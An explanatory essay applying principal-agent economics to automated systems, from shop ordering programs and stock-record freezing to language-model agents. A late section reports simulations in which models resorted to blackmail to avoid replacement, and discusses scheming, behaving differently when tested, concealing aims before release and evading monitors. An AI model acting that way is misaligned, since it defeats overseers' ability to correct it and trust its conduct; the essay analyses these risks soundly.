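# Information asymmetry and agency relations between automated systems and human overseers

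## What is an agency relation, and why does information matter to it?

An agency relation arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to a person or system, the agent, and leaves the agent some freedom in how to carry it out. Patients have this relation with their doctors, and shareholders have it with managers. In many respects, people also have it with the automated systems they rely on, such as hospital monitors that sound an alarm when a patient's pulse changes and programs that reorder a shop's stock. The agent usually has information that the principal lacks, which is often why the principal delegated the task. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and it makes the agent's work hard to judge.

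An automated system often has an overseer, a human who watches it and may override, audit or correct it. The overseer is not always the principal. For example, when a hospital decides to install monitors, the hospital is the principal and the nurse who answers the alarms is the overseer.

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service for them and delegate some authority to decide. That authority is important because an assistant who follows complete instructions has nothing to decide, and the employer need only check whether the assistant followed them. Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly, since a common-law agent has the power to affect the principal's legal relations. *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) points out that garage mechanics and architects are therefore agents to an economist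 but not to a court. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) extends the economic sense to algorithms that optimise an objective but have no interests as humans have them. In this wide sense, the word implies neither consciousness nor selfish motives.

### What the principal cannot see

Hidden action is anything the agent does that the principal cannot observe. A customer who collects a car from the garage cannot tell whether the mechanic replaced a worn part or a sound one. Adam Smith reported a similar complaint from French landlords, whose tenants used the landlords' cattle for carting when they should have been ploughing. The tenants kept all the profit from carting but shared the profit from ploughing with the landlords.

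Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, explained that hidden action causes a problem only when luck also affects the result. If the agent's conduct fully determined the result, the principal could infer the conduct from the result. But when a car breaks down a week after its service, the owner may not be able to tell whether the mechanic was careless or the breakdown was bad luck. Economists call this problem moral hazard, a term from insurance, where fire cover gives a property owner less reason to be careful with matches.

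Hidden information consists of facts about the agent or its situation that the principal cannot observe. Someone applying for life insurance may know far better than the insurer how likely he is to die young. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, people at high risk buy more cover and people at low risk buy less. This is adverse selection, because the hidden fact concerns the agent's type and predates the contract. In moral hazard with hidden action, as Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* describes it, the two parties begin with the same information, but one then takes an action the other cannot observe.

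Information can also become hidden after the contract has begun. In Arrow's example, factory managers in a planned economy learn how much their factory could produce and have reason to hide the figure from the planners, who would set a harder target. The principal may then see everything the agent does and still not know whether it was the right thing to do. A shop owner is in the same position when she can read every order her inventory program places but has not seen the sales data the program used.

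Non-verifiability is the inability to prove to a third party, such as a court or an auditor, what an agent did or whether it met its objective, even when the principal and agent both know. A family and a piano teacher may both know that the lessons were half-hearted, yet neither could prove it to a judge. In 1835 Charles Babbage wanted factory machines to record the work done on them, as a steam engine counts its strokes, because a count that both sides accepted would remove one source of dispute between masters and workmen.

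In *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) say an incentive problem requires both of two conditions: the parties want different things, and the agent knows something the principal does not. Without private information, the principal could write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what she would have done herself. If the parties shared the same aims, they would face only a coordination problem, which economists studied in the theory of teams. Team members want the same outcome and each holds part of the information, so they need to get the right facts to the right person. This can still be hard, even though no member has a reason to hide anything.

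### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling defined agency cost as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on keeping the agent in line, whether by watching him or by setting budget limits, pay policies and operating rules. Bonding costs are the resources the agent may spend to guarantee that he will not harm the principal, or that she will be compensated if he does. The residual loss is the value the principal still loses, despite monitoring and bonding, because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would have served her best.

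The parts of agency costs trade off against one another, so a principal who drives the residual loss to zero may well have overspent on monitoring. Jensen and Meckling therefore argued that a firm can be efficient even when its manager does not maximise its value. They also thought agency costs arise wherever people work together, and gave writing their own paper as an example.

Hidden information leaves the principal worse off even when she designs the best contract available to her. Arrow gives the example of a public utility that knows how many heavy and light users it has but cannot tell which customer is which. If it could, it would charge each type the full amount their package was worth to them. Since it cannot, it has to give heavy users a discount to keep them from taking the package meant for light users. It then does best by making the light users' package slightly smaller than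 it would be if it could tell customers apart. The utility loses little in payments from light users, and the package becomes less tempting to heavy users. Heavy users therefore gain from their private information and the utility distorts its offer, even though nobody has broken a rule.

The principal may be unable to avoid these problems by checking everything the agent does. Arrow wrote in 1968 that because the agent is chosen for specialised knowledge, "the principal can never hope completely to check the agent's performance". Dowding and Taylor, who quote this remark, add that a principal able to monitor perfectly might as well do the job herself. They also argue that the principal's own expertise does not remove the difficulty, since a skilled engineer who takes her car to a garage still depends on the mechanic having looked under the bonnet.

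The corollary is a little too strong. It holds where checking takes about as much work as doing, but sometimes checking takes far less, since anybody can test whether the locksmith's new key turns. Checking can also be harder than doing. *Informed oversight*, an essay about training AI systems by reward, describes an overseer who is more capable than the system she judges but still cannot score its work reliably, because the system may have chosen its answer using considerations that never occurred to her. One of its examples is a partly completed sudoku, which can be easier to produce than to check.

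Giving the principal better information can also lead the agent to work less. Cowen and Glazer (1996) show that this happens under some conditions when the agent earns a fixed prize for any performance above a set mark. An agent whose performance is measured exactly only has to reach the mark, but rough measurement gives it a reason to aim higher in case the principal underestimates its performance. The result depends on the prize being all-or-nothing. Harris and Raviv (1979) developed a theory to explain why employers and insurers so often tie payment to imperfect monitoring.

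Principal-agent theory has a mixed record as a guide to actual contracts, and is more dependable for identifying an information problem than for prescribing a solution. Arrow thought the relation between physician and patient fitted the theory almost perfectly, but physicians' fees did not depend on whether the patient recovered. He attributed such gaps to the cost of writing and enforcing complicated contracts, to judgements of performance that nobody could have specified in advance, and to rewards such as reputation and professional pride that the models leave out. Bolton goes further, arguing that the theory in its most general form makes no robust predictions about what the best incentive contract looks like.

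### A shop and its ordering program

In a simple example, an owner has to order a product before she knows whether the day's demand will be 100 units or 40, which are equally likely. Each unit sold earns 2, and each unit left unsold costs 1.

If she orders 100, she earns 200 on a busy day. On a quiet day 40 sales bring in 80 and the 60 unsold units cost her 60, which leaves 20. Her average is 110. She cannot improve on this by ordering less, since for any order *q* between 40 and 100 the average is

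½ × 2*q* + ½ × (80 − (*q* − 40)) = 60 + *q*/2,

which rises with *q*. Each extra unit has an even chance of earning 2 and an even chance of losing 1, so it is worth buying, until the order reaches 100 and any further unit is certain waste.

Now suppose that a program can see demand before it orders.

| Who orders, and how much | Busy day (100) | Quiet day (40) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, always 100 | 200 | 20 | 110 |
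| Program, exactly the demand | 200 | 80 | 140 |
| Program, the demand plus 20 | 180 | 60 | 120 |

Seeing demand is worth 30 a day, the difference between 140 and 110. The program that always orders 20 units too many wastes 20 of that, but the owner is still 10 a day better off than without the program. In general, a program that orders *b* units too many earns 140 − *b*, so the owner gains from delegating as long as *b* is below 30.

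In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the flawed program leaves a residual loss of 20, so a check that removes the flaw is worth at most 20 a day. If the check costs 5, the owner should pay for it, because the agency cost falls from 20 to 5. If it costs 25, she is better off accepting the flaw. She would be wrong to reject the program only because it falls short of the 140 a perfect one would produce, since she can't reach 140 on her own.

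### Override, audit and correction

An overseer who suspects a fault can do several things about it, and they call for different information.

An override stops or replaces a single decision. To improve on that decision, the overseer needs some information about the case before the decision takes effect. An owner who distrusts the flawed program and changes every order back to 100 returns to an average of 110, which is 10 worse than leaving the program alone. She can do better by reasoning from the orders themselves. An order for 120 exceeds any demand the shop ever faces, so she can safely cut it to 100, which raises her average to 130. To cut an order for 60 to 40, she must also believe that the program orders 60 only on quiet days. If demand could take any value, 60 might be right, and she could not detect the flaw from the number alone.

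An audit checks a system's records, workings or results against evidence that the system did not produce. It can take place after the event, so the auditor does not need to know today's demand in advance. In the shop, counting the shelves at closing time would be enough to show that 20 units are left over every evening, busy or quiet. But a count would not reveal the opposite flaw. A program that always orders 20 units too few sells 80 on a busy day and 20 on a quiet one, and earns an average of 100, which is less than the owner earns by herself. It leaves an empty shelf every evening, just as a perfect program would. To detect the shortage, the auditor needs a record of the customers who went away with nothing.

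To correct a system's later decisions, the overseer has to know the pattern of the error. Suppose the owner has found 20 surplus units on a busy day. The program might be adding 20 units to every order, or it might be adding a fifth. If she assumes it adds a fifth and scales all orders down to match, the busy-day order falls correctly from 120 to 100. But if it actually adds 20, the quiet-day order falls only from 60 to 50 when it should fall to 40, and 10 units go to waste every quiet day. She could have identified the error by counting the surplus on one quiet day, because a surplus of a fifth would have been 8 units, not 20. She also needs access to the program's workings, or a supplier who has it.

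The remedies an overseer can use depend partly on her place in the process. Dowding and Taylor use Ivanov's 2023 classification, in which humans are "in the loop" when the system only recommends and a person decides, "on the loop" when the system decides and a person can override it, and "out of the loop" when nobody can override individual decisions. In the shop, the program might print a suggested order for the owner to send, send the order at six o'clock unless she cancels it, or send it with no chance to cancel. If she is busy with a customer at six, no order goes out under the first arrangement, and any bad order goes out under the second.

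The classification describes who has authority, but not who has information. An owner in the loop makes the final decision on every order, but if she cannot see demand, she has little to base it on beyond the program's own suggestion. An owner out of the loop can still count the stock in the evening and have the program changed, although she must pay for whatever it has already ordered.

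## Can a machine with no interests of its own be an agent?

Economists built principal-agent theory around people with interests of their own, such as a tenant who wants the profit from carting or a mechanic who may want to charge for needless work. For Laffont and Martimort, an incentive problem requires both private information and a difference in aims, so the theory might seem not to apply to an ordering program, which has no aims.

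Several writers argue that the theory still applies, because a machine can depart from its principal's wishes without having any of its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) traces such departures to gaps in what the principal can specify and see. She cannot write down her whole objective, and the system optimises what she wrote, so a support system told to resolve tickets quickly may close them with the problem unsolved. The system also draws on sources she never sees, such as a vendor's web page, and may act on information she would have rejected. She sees the system's results but not the steps that led to them.

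Dowding and Taylor call such departures "opportunism", but warn that the word has no psychological or moral meaning when the agent is an algorithm. In one of their examples, a viewer believes she is choosing action films, while a recommender detects that pictures of flames, smoke and damaged buildings predict her choices better than the genre does. Its suggestions may suit her while the catalogue stays much the same. With a wider catalogue, it could recommend a documentary about firefighters, because it never tracked her reasons.

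### Objectives, information and principals

LaCroix (2026) makes the case most fully in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. AI researchers use "alignment" for the task of making systems act as people intend. LaCroix defines the alignment problem in terms of a human principal delegating a task to an AI agent. The problem can arise whenever the agent's objective function (the mathematical statement of what it optimises) differs from the principal's true objective, or there are information asymmetries between principal and agent.

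He describes alignment along three axes. The objectives axis concerns how well the formal objective captures what people want. The information axis concerns how far people can observe and verify what the system does. The principals axis concerns whose aims count, since developers, users, regulators and the people a system affects often want different things. Predictive policing shows how the axes interact. Its stated aim is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. Areas with more patrols produce more arrests, so they are assigned still more patrols, and their residents are the least able to get the model corrected.

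The "or" in LaCroix's definition is harder to defend than the axes. In the shop, the perfect program sees demand and the owner does not, yet she earns 140 a day, the most anyone could. An information asymmetry therefore does no harm by itself. It does harm if the owner, unable to tell that the program is perfect, overrides its orders, or if the program lacks a fact that only she has. LaCroix writes that a system with a perfect objective may still fail to be aligned because nobody can effectively monitor or verify its outputs. This conflates a system that serves its principal badly with one whose principal cannot tell how well it serves her, a problem that better evidence would solve without any change to the system.

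A wrong objective also does its full damage only when the owner lacks information. An owner who knew each day's demand and saw each order before it went out could correct the flawed program every time. The surplus would disappear, though she would be doing the program's job herself. Laffont and Martimort's requirement of both differing aims and unequal information therefore applies fairly well to machines, provided that a badly written objective counts as a difference in aims. LaCroix's practical conclusion also holds, because perfecting the objective is not enough when people can't tell whether to rely on the result.

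### Do the three information problems carry over?

LaCroix finds a counterpart in AI for each of the textbook information problems. Non-verifiability corresponds to scalable oversight, the difficulty of checking systems as they become larger and more widespread. Moral hazard corresponds to internal operations that nobody can fully observe, and includes systems that try unsafe actions while learning and models that behave unpredictably on unfamiliar data. Adverse selection corresponds to the "black box" problem, in which people delegate to neural networks without understanding how they work or what went into their training data. Neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers.

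This is a good list of what an overseer cannot see, but the economic terms fit it less well. That matters to anyone hoping to use the economists' remedies.

LaCroix extends non-verifiability to cases where the principal cannot tell whether the agent met the objective. Such a principal is worse off than one who knows but cannot prove it. When both parties know the truth, a contract can require each to report it, and the reports can be compared. This fails when an owner cannot tell whether today's order was right, because she has nothing to report.

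Moral hazard requires conduct that changes when nobody is watching. A mechanic may take more care when the customer is standing beside the car, but the ordering program places the same order whether or not the owner reads it. Monitoring the program can therefore reveal faults but not deter them. Likewise, LaCroix's model that fails on unfamiliar data would fail just as often under observation. As with human agents, though, it is difficult to work back from a bad result to its cause.

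Adverse selection requires an agent that knows its own type and can decide whether to accept the terms, as a life insurance applicant does. An ordinary neural network does neither. Its opacity also continues after the principal deploys it, so LaCroix's examples of adverse selection and moral hazard overlap. The vendor is a better candidate for the informed party. A company that has seen all its test results and publishes only the flattering ones is like someone selling a used car with a fault he knows about.

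### Information that nobody has

A mechanic who overcharges knows what he did, whereas with some algorithms nobody fully knows. Dowding and Taylor explain this with a classification that Burrell published in 2016, which separates three sources of opacity:

- Secrecy, when a company hides its code, whether to keep competitors from copying it or to stop spammers from outwitting a filter.
- Technical illiteracy, when the code is open but most people cannot understand it.
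- Complexity, when the scale and character of the computation defeat even the engineers who designed the system.

They illustrate complexity with ChatGPT, which they say performed some 175 billion calculations to choose each word. Engineers could in principle follow every calculation, but they lack the time and working memory, and doing so would only repeat the machine's work. They might also fail to recognise the patterns it had used.

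Secrecy is easier to overcome with a simple program than with a person. Nobody can inspect a mechanic's intentions, but a company can open its code to a trusted auditor, who can then confirm what the program will do. An auditor can confirm much less about a large neural network by reading its code.

Dowding and Taylor conclude that, between a knowledgeable user and a complex algorithm, the problem is missing information rather than unequal information. This is truer of reasons than of facts. Suppose the shop's program is a neural network that uses sales data the owner has not read. A printout would give her the data, but neither she nor the supplier may be able to explain why the network turned those data into an order for 120. Someone would first have to work out the explanation, perhaps by reverse-engineering the network or by replacing it with a simpler model, which might predict less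 accurately.

### Serving the vendor as well as the user

A machine with no interests of its own often serves those of the company behind it. Dowding and Taylor borrow Andeweg's term "double agent" for an algorithm that serves both its user and a technology company. For example, an online shop might steer customers towards goods with a higher markup instead of those that best match their preferences. The company can exploit a customer's ignorance, although the algorithm itself cannot, and the opacity of the system makes this harder to detect.

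The owner with 20 surplus units every evening has reason to ask who wrote her program. An independent software firm would probably want to fix the fault as soon as she reported it. A wholesaler who supplied both the program and her stock makes a sale on every surplus unit, so he may be slow to find anything wrong. The code could be identical in both cases. Dowding and Taylor point out that a user who gets a bad result cannot immediately tell which form of opacity or which agent to blame, and they look to institutions such as competition and certification for a remedy.

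The vendor's role is the easiest to defend as an agency relation, because a company has interests in the ordinary sense and responds to payment. LaCroix's principals axis leads to a similar point. Calling a system aligned makes little sense without saying with whom, since it may be well aligned with the company that deploys it and badly aligned with the person using it.

### Agency or teamwork?

An economist could accept all this about vendors and still object that there is no agency problem between the user and the machine. When interests coincide, the relevant theory is team theory, which Marschak and Radner set out in 1972. It covers what each member should observe, what to tell the others and how to act on what they hear. Incentives play no role because no member gains from a false report.

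The objection is correct for any system that shares its user's objective, and some formal models of human oversight assume this. But a program pursues the objective someone wrote for it, which can omit things the user cares about. LaCroix observes that a model cannot distinguish the proxy from the task it approximates. A program designed only to keep the shelf from running empty can order 100 units on a quiet day and still get a perfect score. Better demand data would not reduce the waste, because waste does not lower the score. When a loss remains even after the system has every relevant fact about the case, the user and the system are not a team in Marschak and Radner's sense.

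### Pay and punishment

Another objection is that a program cannot spend a bonus or fear dismissal, so the contracts that economists design would have no effect on it. Darapaneni and colleagues agree that incentive pay "has no purchase" on an artificial agent. That leaves them with monitoring and with bonding, by which they mean constraints built into the system. For example, a cap of 100 on the shop's orders would trim the flawed program's busy-day orders without anybody having to read them.

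The principal must then decide how much to monitor. Darapaneni and colleagues write the expected cost of each action as

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*),

where *a* is the share of actions the system takes without human review, *c* is the cost of reviewing an action, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If *h* is greater than *c*, reviewing everything is cheapest. If *h* is smaller and errors spread, the cost is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), or with no review at all if that figure exceeds 1. With *β* at 1.5 and harm at 0.3 of the review cost, the best value of *a* is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. When harm rises to 0.8 of the review cost, they should review all but 8% of them. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured these quantities, so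 the numbers only illustrate the shape of the trade-off.

Training also serves some of the purposes that pay serves among people. Designers score a learned model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. But an employee on commission brings other motives to the job, including the professional pride that Arrow thought the economic models leave out, and these may restrain him when the commission rewards the wrong thing. A learned model has only what its training gave it, so a mistake in the score can do more damage than a mistake in a pay scheme.

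### When the human knows more

In the textbook case the agent is better informed than the principal, but when the agent is a machine, the human often knows more, particularly about what she wants. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes the information asymmetry between people and AI systems as running in both directions. In economics, Laffont and Martimort include an "informed principal" among the extensions of their basic model, so the objection counts only against the simplest version of the theory.

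Suppose the program predicts busy days from its sales data, but on a quarter of those days the council closes the street and demand drops to 40. Only the owner reads the council's notices. Without her help, the program's best order is 100, which earns 155 on average (three-quarters of 200 plus a quarter of 20). If she enters each closure, the program orders 40 on those days and the average rises to 170. Her messages are worth 15 per predicted busy day, and she should send them if they cost her less than that on average. This is a team problem in which the program is the uninformed member.

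Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the human's goal as something the machine doesn't fully know. In its analysis, a robot that takes orders from a person must sometimes deviate from them to improve on her performance. If its model of her preferences omits something she cares about, however, there will always be some chance that it chooses a worse action. The dissertation proposes systems that remain uncertain about the goal, which gives them an incentive to get human supervision. In effect, this proposal treats a difference in objectives as missing information about what the human wants.

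Closing such a gap can be difficult even when both sides want the same thing. In another of the dissertation's models, a robot helps a person choose repeatedly among options whose value she does not know at first. The pair can learn as well as possible if she uses her choices purely as a code to tell the robot what she has seen. But if the robot interprets her choices using a different code, the results can be arbitrarily bad.

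### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Even a principal who knows exactly what she wants cannot write all of it down. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what to do in every circumstance, and real contracts are incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare such contracts with the reward function of an AI system, the score it learns to maximise. The function captures only part of the behaviour its designers intend.

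Among people, law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts and instructions. An owner who tells a new assistant to keep the shelf full does not have to add that he must not block the fire exit with boxes, because he knows that shops need fire exits and can guess what she would say. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can replicate the reasoning people use to connect a contract to law and custom. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on both the economics and the common law of agency to analyse AI systems that carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement.

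The comparison helps explain why a small omission can cause large losses. A system that maximises a score will sacrifice any amount of what the score leaves out for a small gain. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses, because the things the person values compete for the same resources. In a shop, for example, extra shelf space for a product that counts towards the score has to come from products that do not. The dissertation's theoretical solutions are to revise the incentives as the work proceeds and to limit the system's impact.

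The comparison between contracts and reward functions is weaker once an unforeseen case arises. The parties to a contract know it is incomplete, so they can stop and renegotiate. An ordinary reward function still scores the unforeseen case, and the score does not show that the designer never considered it.

### Can a program collect a rent?

An agency rent is what an agent gains beyond the least it would accept for the job, because the principal cannot monitor it perfectly. Suppose the shop owner hires an assistant who can raise the chance of a good day from 0.4 to 0.8 by working hard, at a cost to himself of 10. If she could see his effort, she would pay him 10 for it. She sees only the result, so she offers a bonus *w* for a good day, and she cannot fine him for a bad one. He works hard only if

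0.8*w* − 10 ≥ 0.4*w*,

which means the bonus must be at least 25. His average pay is then 20, and he keeps a rent of 10. Competition could remove the rent if rival applicants were able to pay the owner up front for the job.

Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue imperfect proxies for human goals and some come to seek influence. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson took this as a forecast that rents would grow until people were worse off in absolute terms. He knew of no support for that forecast in the large academic literature on agency. He thought it more plausible that capable AI systems would produce more for their principals while also taking more for themselves.

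The principal-agent literature is weak evidence on the question. Most of its models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, but the accidents people fear from AI involve actions that nobody anticipated. The models also tend to assume enforceable contracts and rarely include an agent more capable than its principal. Hanson has replied that models with a less rational principal show no huge rents, but few such models exist. Christiano's scenario may not need huge rents, because ordinary ones could accumulate until AI systems held more influence than people. Models of delegation also measure the size of a rent without predicting how the agent will use it.

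Another difficulty is that rent and loss are different. The assistant keeps his 10, while the 20 a day that the flawed program wastes may benefit nobody. A machine with nothing to gain can therefore cause a large residual loss without collecting any rent, and modest rents among human agents don't limit the losses machines can cause. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* applies the concept of loss, rather than rent, to machines and measures it against what the principal authorised the system to do.

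### Language-model agents with goals of their own

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that some machines now meet both classical conditions. They consider systems in which a supervisor, which may be a person or a language model, divides a task among several agents built on language models and combines their answers.

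The agents acquire private information by working, because each has its own instructions, tools and context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once). The supervisor sees only what the agents pass on, and would have to process every intermediate step to see everything. A model's written reasoning may also misrepresent the computation that produced its answer. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that losses of the principal's intent would accumulate along a chain of such agents even if none had a goal of its own. If each handover preserves 97% of that intent, a chain of five loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%.

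Rauba and colleagues cite simulations reported by Lynch and colleagues in 2025 as evidence of conflicting goals. Models from every developer in the study at least sometimes resorted to acts such as blackmail when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Researchers call the covert pursuit of conflicting goals scheming. Rauba and colleagues classify it as moral hazard when a system already works against its principal in secret, and as adverse selection when a system behaves well to win trust that it plans to exploit later.

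These systems fit the classical terms better than LaCroix's examples do. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its conduct depends on whether anyone is watching. A model that hides its aims before release misrepresents its type, much as an insurance applicant might misrepresent their risk. Dowding and Taylor explicitly set such cases aside in 2024 by assuming that automated agents cannot form their own preferences or intentionally conceal them.

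The simulations show that such conduct can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary work, because they put the models under a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals. Rauba and colleagues defend the assumption that agents are rational by pointing out that developers train language models to optimise an objective. But a model does not necessarily pursue that objective, or any other stable goal, after training.

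They also concede that it is unclear what would count as a contract with a language model, and suggest treating the model's release outside the laboratory as the moment of contracting. Their remedies include incentive schemes, but they leave open what could serve as an incentive for a model. The theory is therefore more useful for describing these agents than for controlling them.

How much of agency theory applies depends on the machine. The table lists a fixed rule, which people wrote and can read; a learned model, which got its behaviour from training; and a goal-directed agent, whose aims may conflict with its principal's.

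| Part of the theory | Fixed rule | Learned model | Goal-directed AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in aims | Errors in the rule, or the vendor's interests | Also a flawed training score | Also goals of its own |
| Hidden information | Facts about the case | Also reasons that nobody can state | Also facts it may withhold |
| Moral hazard | Vendor only | Mainly the vendor | Yes, if its conduct depends on being watched |
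| Adverse selection | Vendor only | Vendor only | Yes, if it conceals its aims before release |
| Pay and penalties | Affect the vendor | Affect the vendor; training scores shape the model | Unclear what would count as pay |
| Monitoring and built-in limits | Apply | Apply, but faults are harder to interpret | Apply, but it may try to evade them |
| Agency rents | Vendor only | Vendor only | Possible if it can keep and use resources |

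## How do alarms and stock-control programs come to know more than their overseers?

An overseer can read every line of a fixed rule and still not know the facts it is being applied to. Alarms and stock-control programs come to have more information than their overseers in three ways, none of which requires learning or a conflict of aims. Their scanners and probes detect events where the overseer is not looking. They compress what they detect into a short message, such as a red light or the words "in stock". They can also process events faster than a person can follow them.

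The system's information can also be false. An overseer who sees only the message may be unable to tell whether it is true, and often the system cannot distinguish true messages from false ones either.

### A reorder rule, step by step

Many shops leave reordering stock to a program. It keeps a count of each product, adding the units in each delivery and subtracting one for each unit scanned at the till. When the count falls to a set level, called the reorder point, the program orders more.

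Suppose a shop's stock-control program orders more tea when its count falls to 3 packets. After a delivery, the count is 12. Nine sales bring it down to 3, and the program orders more without the manager having to look at the shelf.

The program lowers its count only when the till scans an item. If a thief takes a packet, the count is one too high, and later deliveries don't correct it because the program only adds deliveries and subtracts sales. If five packets disappear this way over several months, the count will be five too high.

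| Moment | Record | Shelf | Does the program order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a delivery | 12 | 7 | No |
| After 4 sales | 8 | 3 | No |
| After 7 sales | 5 | 0 | No |
| A month later | 5 | 0 | No |

The program's record shows five packets of tea in stock, but none are left to sell. The program will order more only when the record falls to three, and only sales can lower it. *Retail Inventory Management When Records Are Inaccurate*, a study of programs that allow for such errors, calls this "freezing". A manager who checks the screen sees five packets in stock.

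Supply Chain Management Review's *Inventory accuracy essential but often overlooked* explains that whether a product freezes depends on the size of the error relative to the reorder point. If only two packets had disappeared, the record would have reached 3 with one packet still on the shelf, and the program would still have ordered, though late. The tea freezes only when the record overstates the stock by more than 3. A higher reorder point would give more protection, but the shop would have to hold more stock, and further thefts could still cause a freeze.

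The freeze can cost more than the thefts that caused it. If each packet costs the shop 3 and sells for 5, the five missing packets cost 15. Each customer who finds the shelf empty costs the shop 2 in lost profit, so by the eighth customer the freeze has cost more than the thefts. Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, used mathematical models and simulations to show that even a small rate of undetected loss can cause severe shortages, and that the lost revenue can far exceed the value of the missing stock.

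A stock record can also be too low. The program then orders more than the shop needs, which raises the cost of holding stock, as Kök and Shang (2007) point out in *Inspection and Replenishment Policies for Systems with Inventory Record Inaccuracy*. But the product stays on sale, so sales keep changing its record.

In the freeze, the program has a sales history that the manager has not read, but it has no information about the shelf. A customer in the aisle has more information about the tea than either of them. In a warehouse, staff will probably discover the error when they go to fetch the goods. *Inventory Systems with Imperfect Asset Information* uses the term "warehouse denial" for this situation, in which the records show enough stock to fill an order but staff cannot find it. In a self-service shop, the customer may simply leave. Chehrazi (2025), in *Exact Characterization of the Jointly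 Optimal Restocking and Auditing Policy*, models a retailer with both gaps, who observes demand only when it leads to a sale and cannot observe stock losses at all.

### How often is the record wrong?

Errors in stock records are common. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% did not match the stock in the store. Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the errors, so a manager could not safely assume that the problem was confined to other stores. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4%, and most of the variation was among individual products.

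Chicago Booth's summary of a study by DeHoratius, Raman and Zeynep Ton describes some of the causes of errors in stock records. A cashier with one lemon and one plain yogurt may scan the lemon one twice. The lemon record is then one too low and the plain record one too high, although the customer has paid for two yogurts and the till balances. Sales staff may exchange one size of a garment for another without scanning either. Distribution centres send the wrong goods, and stores do not always check what has arrived.

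A hidden shortage can then distort the demand forecast. If a product is missing from the shelf but recorded as in stock, the program has a run of days with no sales and no evidence that customers wanted it. According to Chicago Booth's summary, a retailer may drop a popular product for this reason.

Grocers have much the same problem. In *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025) compared stock records with physical counts in 11 stores of an upmarket British supermarket chain. Of about 140,000 records, 64.7% were wrong, with 39.4% too high and 25.3% too low. Records were less accurate for perishable products and for products the stores held in large quantities or restocked often. They were slightly more accurate for products on promotion, perhaps because staff watched those more closely.

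How bad this is depends on what counts as an error. *Improving Inventory Record Accuracy* (2026), published by ECR Retail Loss, the industry group that commissioned the grocery project, warns that "95% accurate" can mean almost anything. Only 35% of the records that Rekik and colleagues studied matched the shelf exactly, but 77% came within five units. A tolerance of five is too generous for the tea, because overstating its stock by four is enough to freeze it.

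Estimates of the cost also vary. According to Rekik and colleagues, DeHoratius and Raman's simulation put the sales lost to freezing at about 1%, which they regarded as a lower bound. Chicago Booth's summary reports that inaccurate records cut profits by more than 10% at a retailer whose other figures match those in DeHoratius and Raman's study. The estimates may be compatible, since a shop keeps only part of each sale as profit and the larger figure also covers surplus stock.

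### What a stock count recovers

Counting the shelves corrects a false stock record, so it offers a way to measure how much the error was costing. Rekik and colleagues tried this in two city-centre convenience stores that the retailer had matched for them. Both stores had a full count at the start. About six months later, a contractor recounted one, and the researchers compared sales of 5,657 products over the two months before the recount and the two months after.

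Sales fell in both stores after the second count, but less in the store where it took place. The difference was £0.40 per product, or 11% of average sales. Perishable products gained about four times as much in pounds as the rest, mainly because they sell more. As a share of sales, the gains were similar, at roughly 11% for perishables and 10% for the rest.

Rekik and colleagues found that the whole sales gain came from products whose records had been too high, as we would expect if freezing had been holding sales down. Products with accurate records showed no measurable gain, which suggests that tidying the store for the count was not enough to raise sales.

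The evidence for this split is weaker than it looks. The equation compares the product groups after the count without adjusting for how well each group sold before it. Across the 11 stores, products with overstated records tended to bring in more revenue anyway, so part of their apparent gain may predate the count. The 11% figure avoids that problem but comes from a single pair of stores, and roadworks outside one of them could have affected the comparison.

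### Finding an empty shelf from the sales data

A full stock count takes a lot of labour, and the program's sales data already offer a clue to where the errors are. If a product that normally sells every day stops selling, its shelf may be empty.

Suppose that a product has an 80% chance of selling at least once on any day when it is on the shelf, and that there is a 5% chance beforehand that the shelf is empty. After *n* days without a sale, the chance that the shelf is empty is

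0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ).

This gives a 21% chance of an empty shelf after one day without a sale, 57% after two and 87% after three. Days without a sale are much weaker evidence when a product sells slowly. If it has only a 10% chance of selling on a given day, three days without a sale raise the chance of an empty shelf to just 7%, and it takes 46 days to reach 87%.

*Retail Inventory Management When Records Are Inaccurate* develops a program that works this way. The program keeps a probability for each possible stock level, rather than a single count, and updates the probabilities after every sale, delivery or day without sales. It avoids freezing, and in simulations it recovered much of what inaccurate records had cost. A screen showing an 87% chance of an empty shelf would also give the manager a reason to check it.

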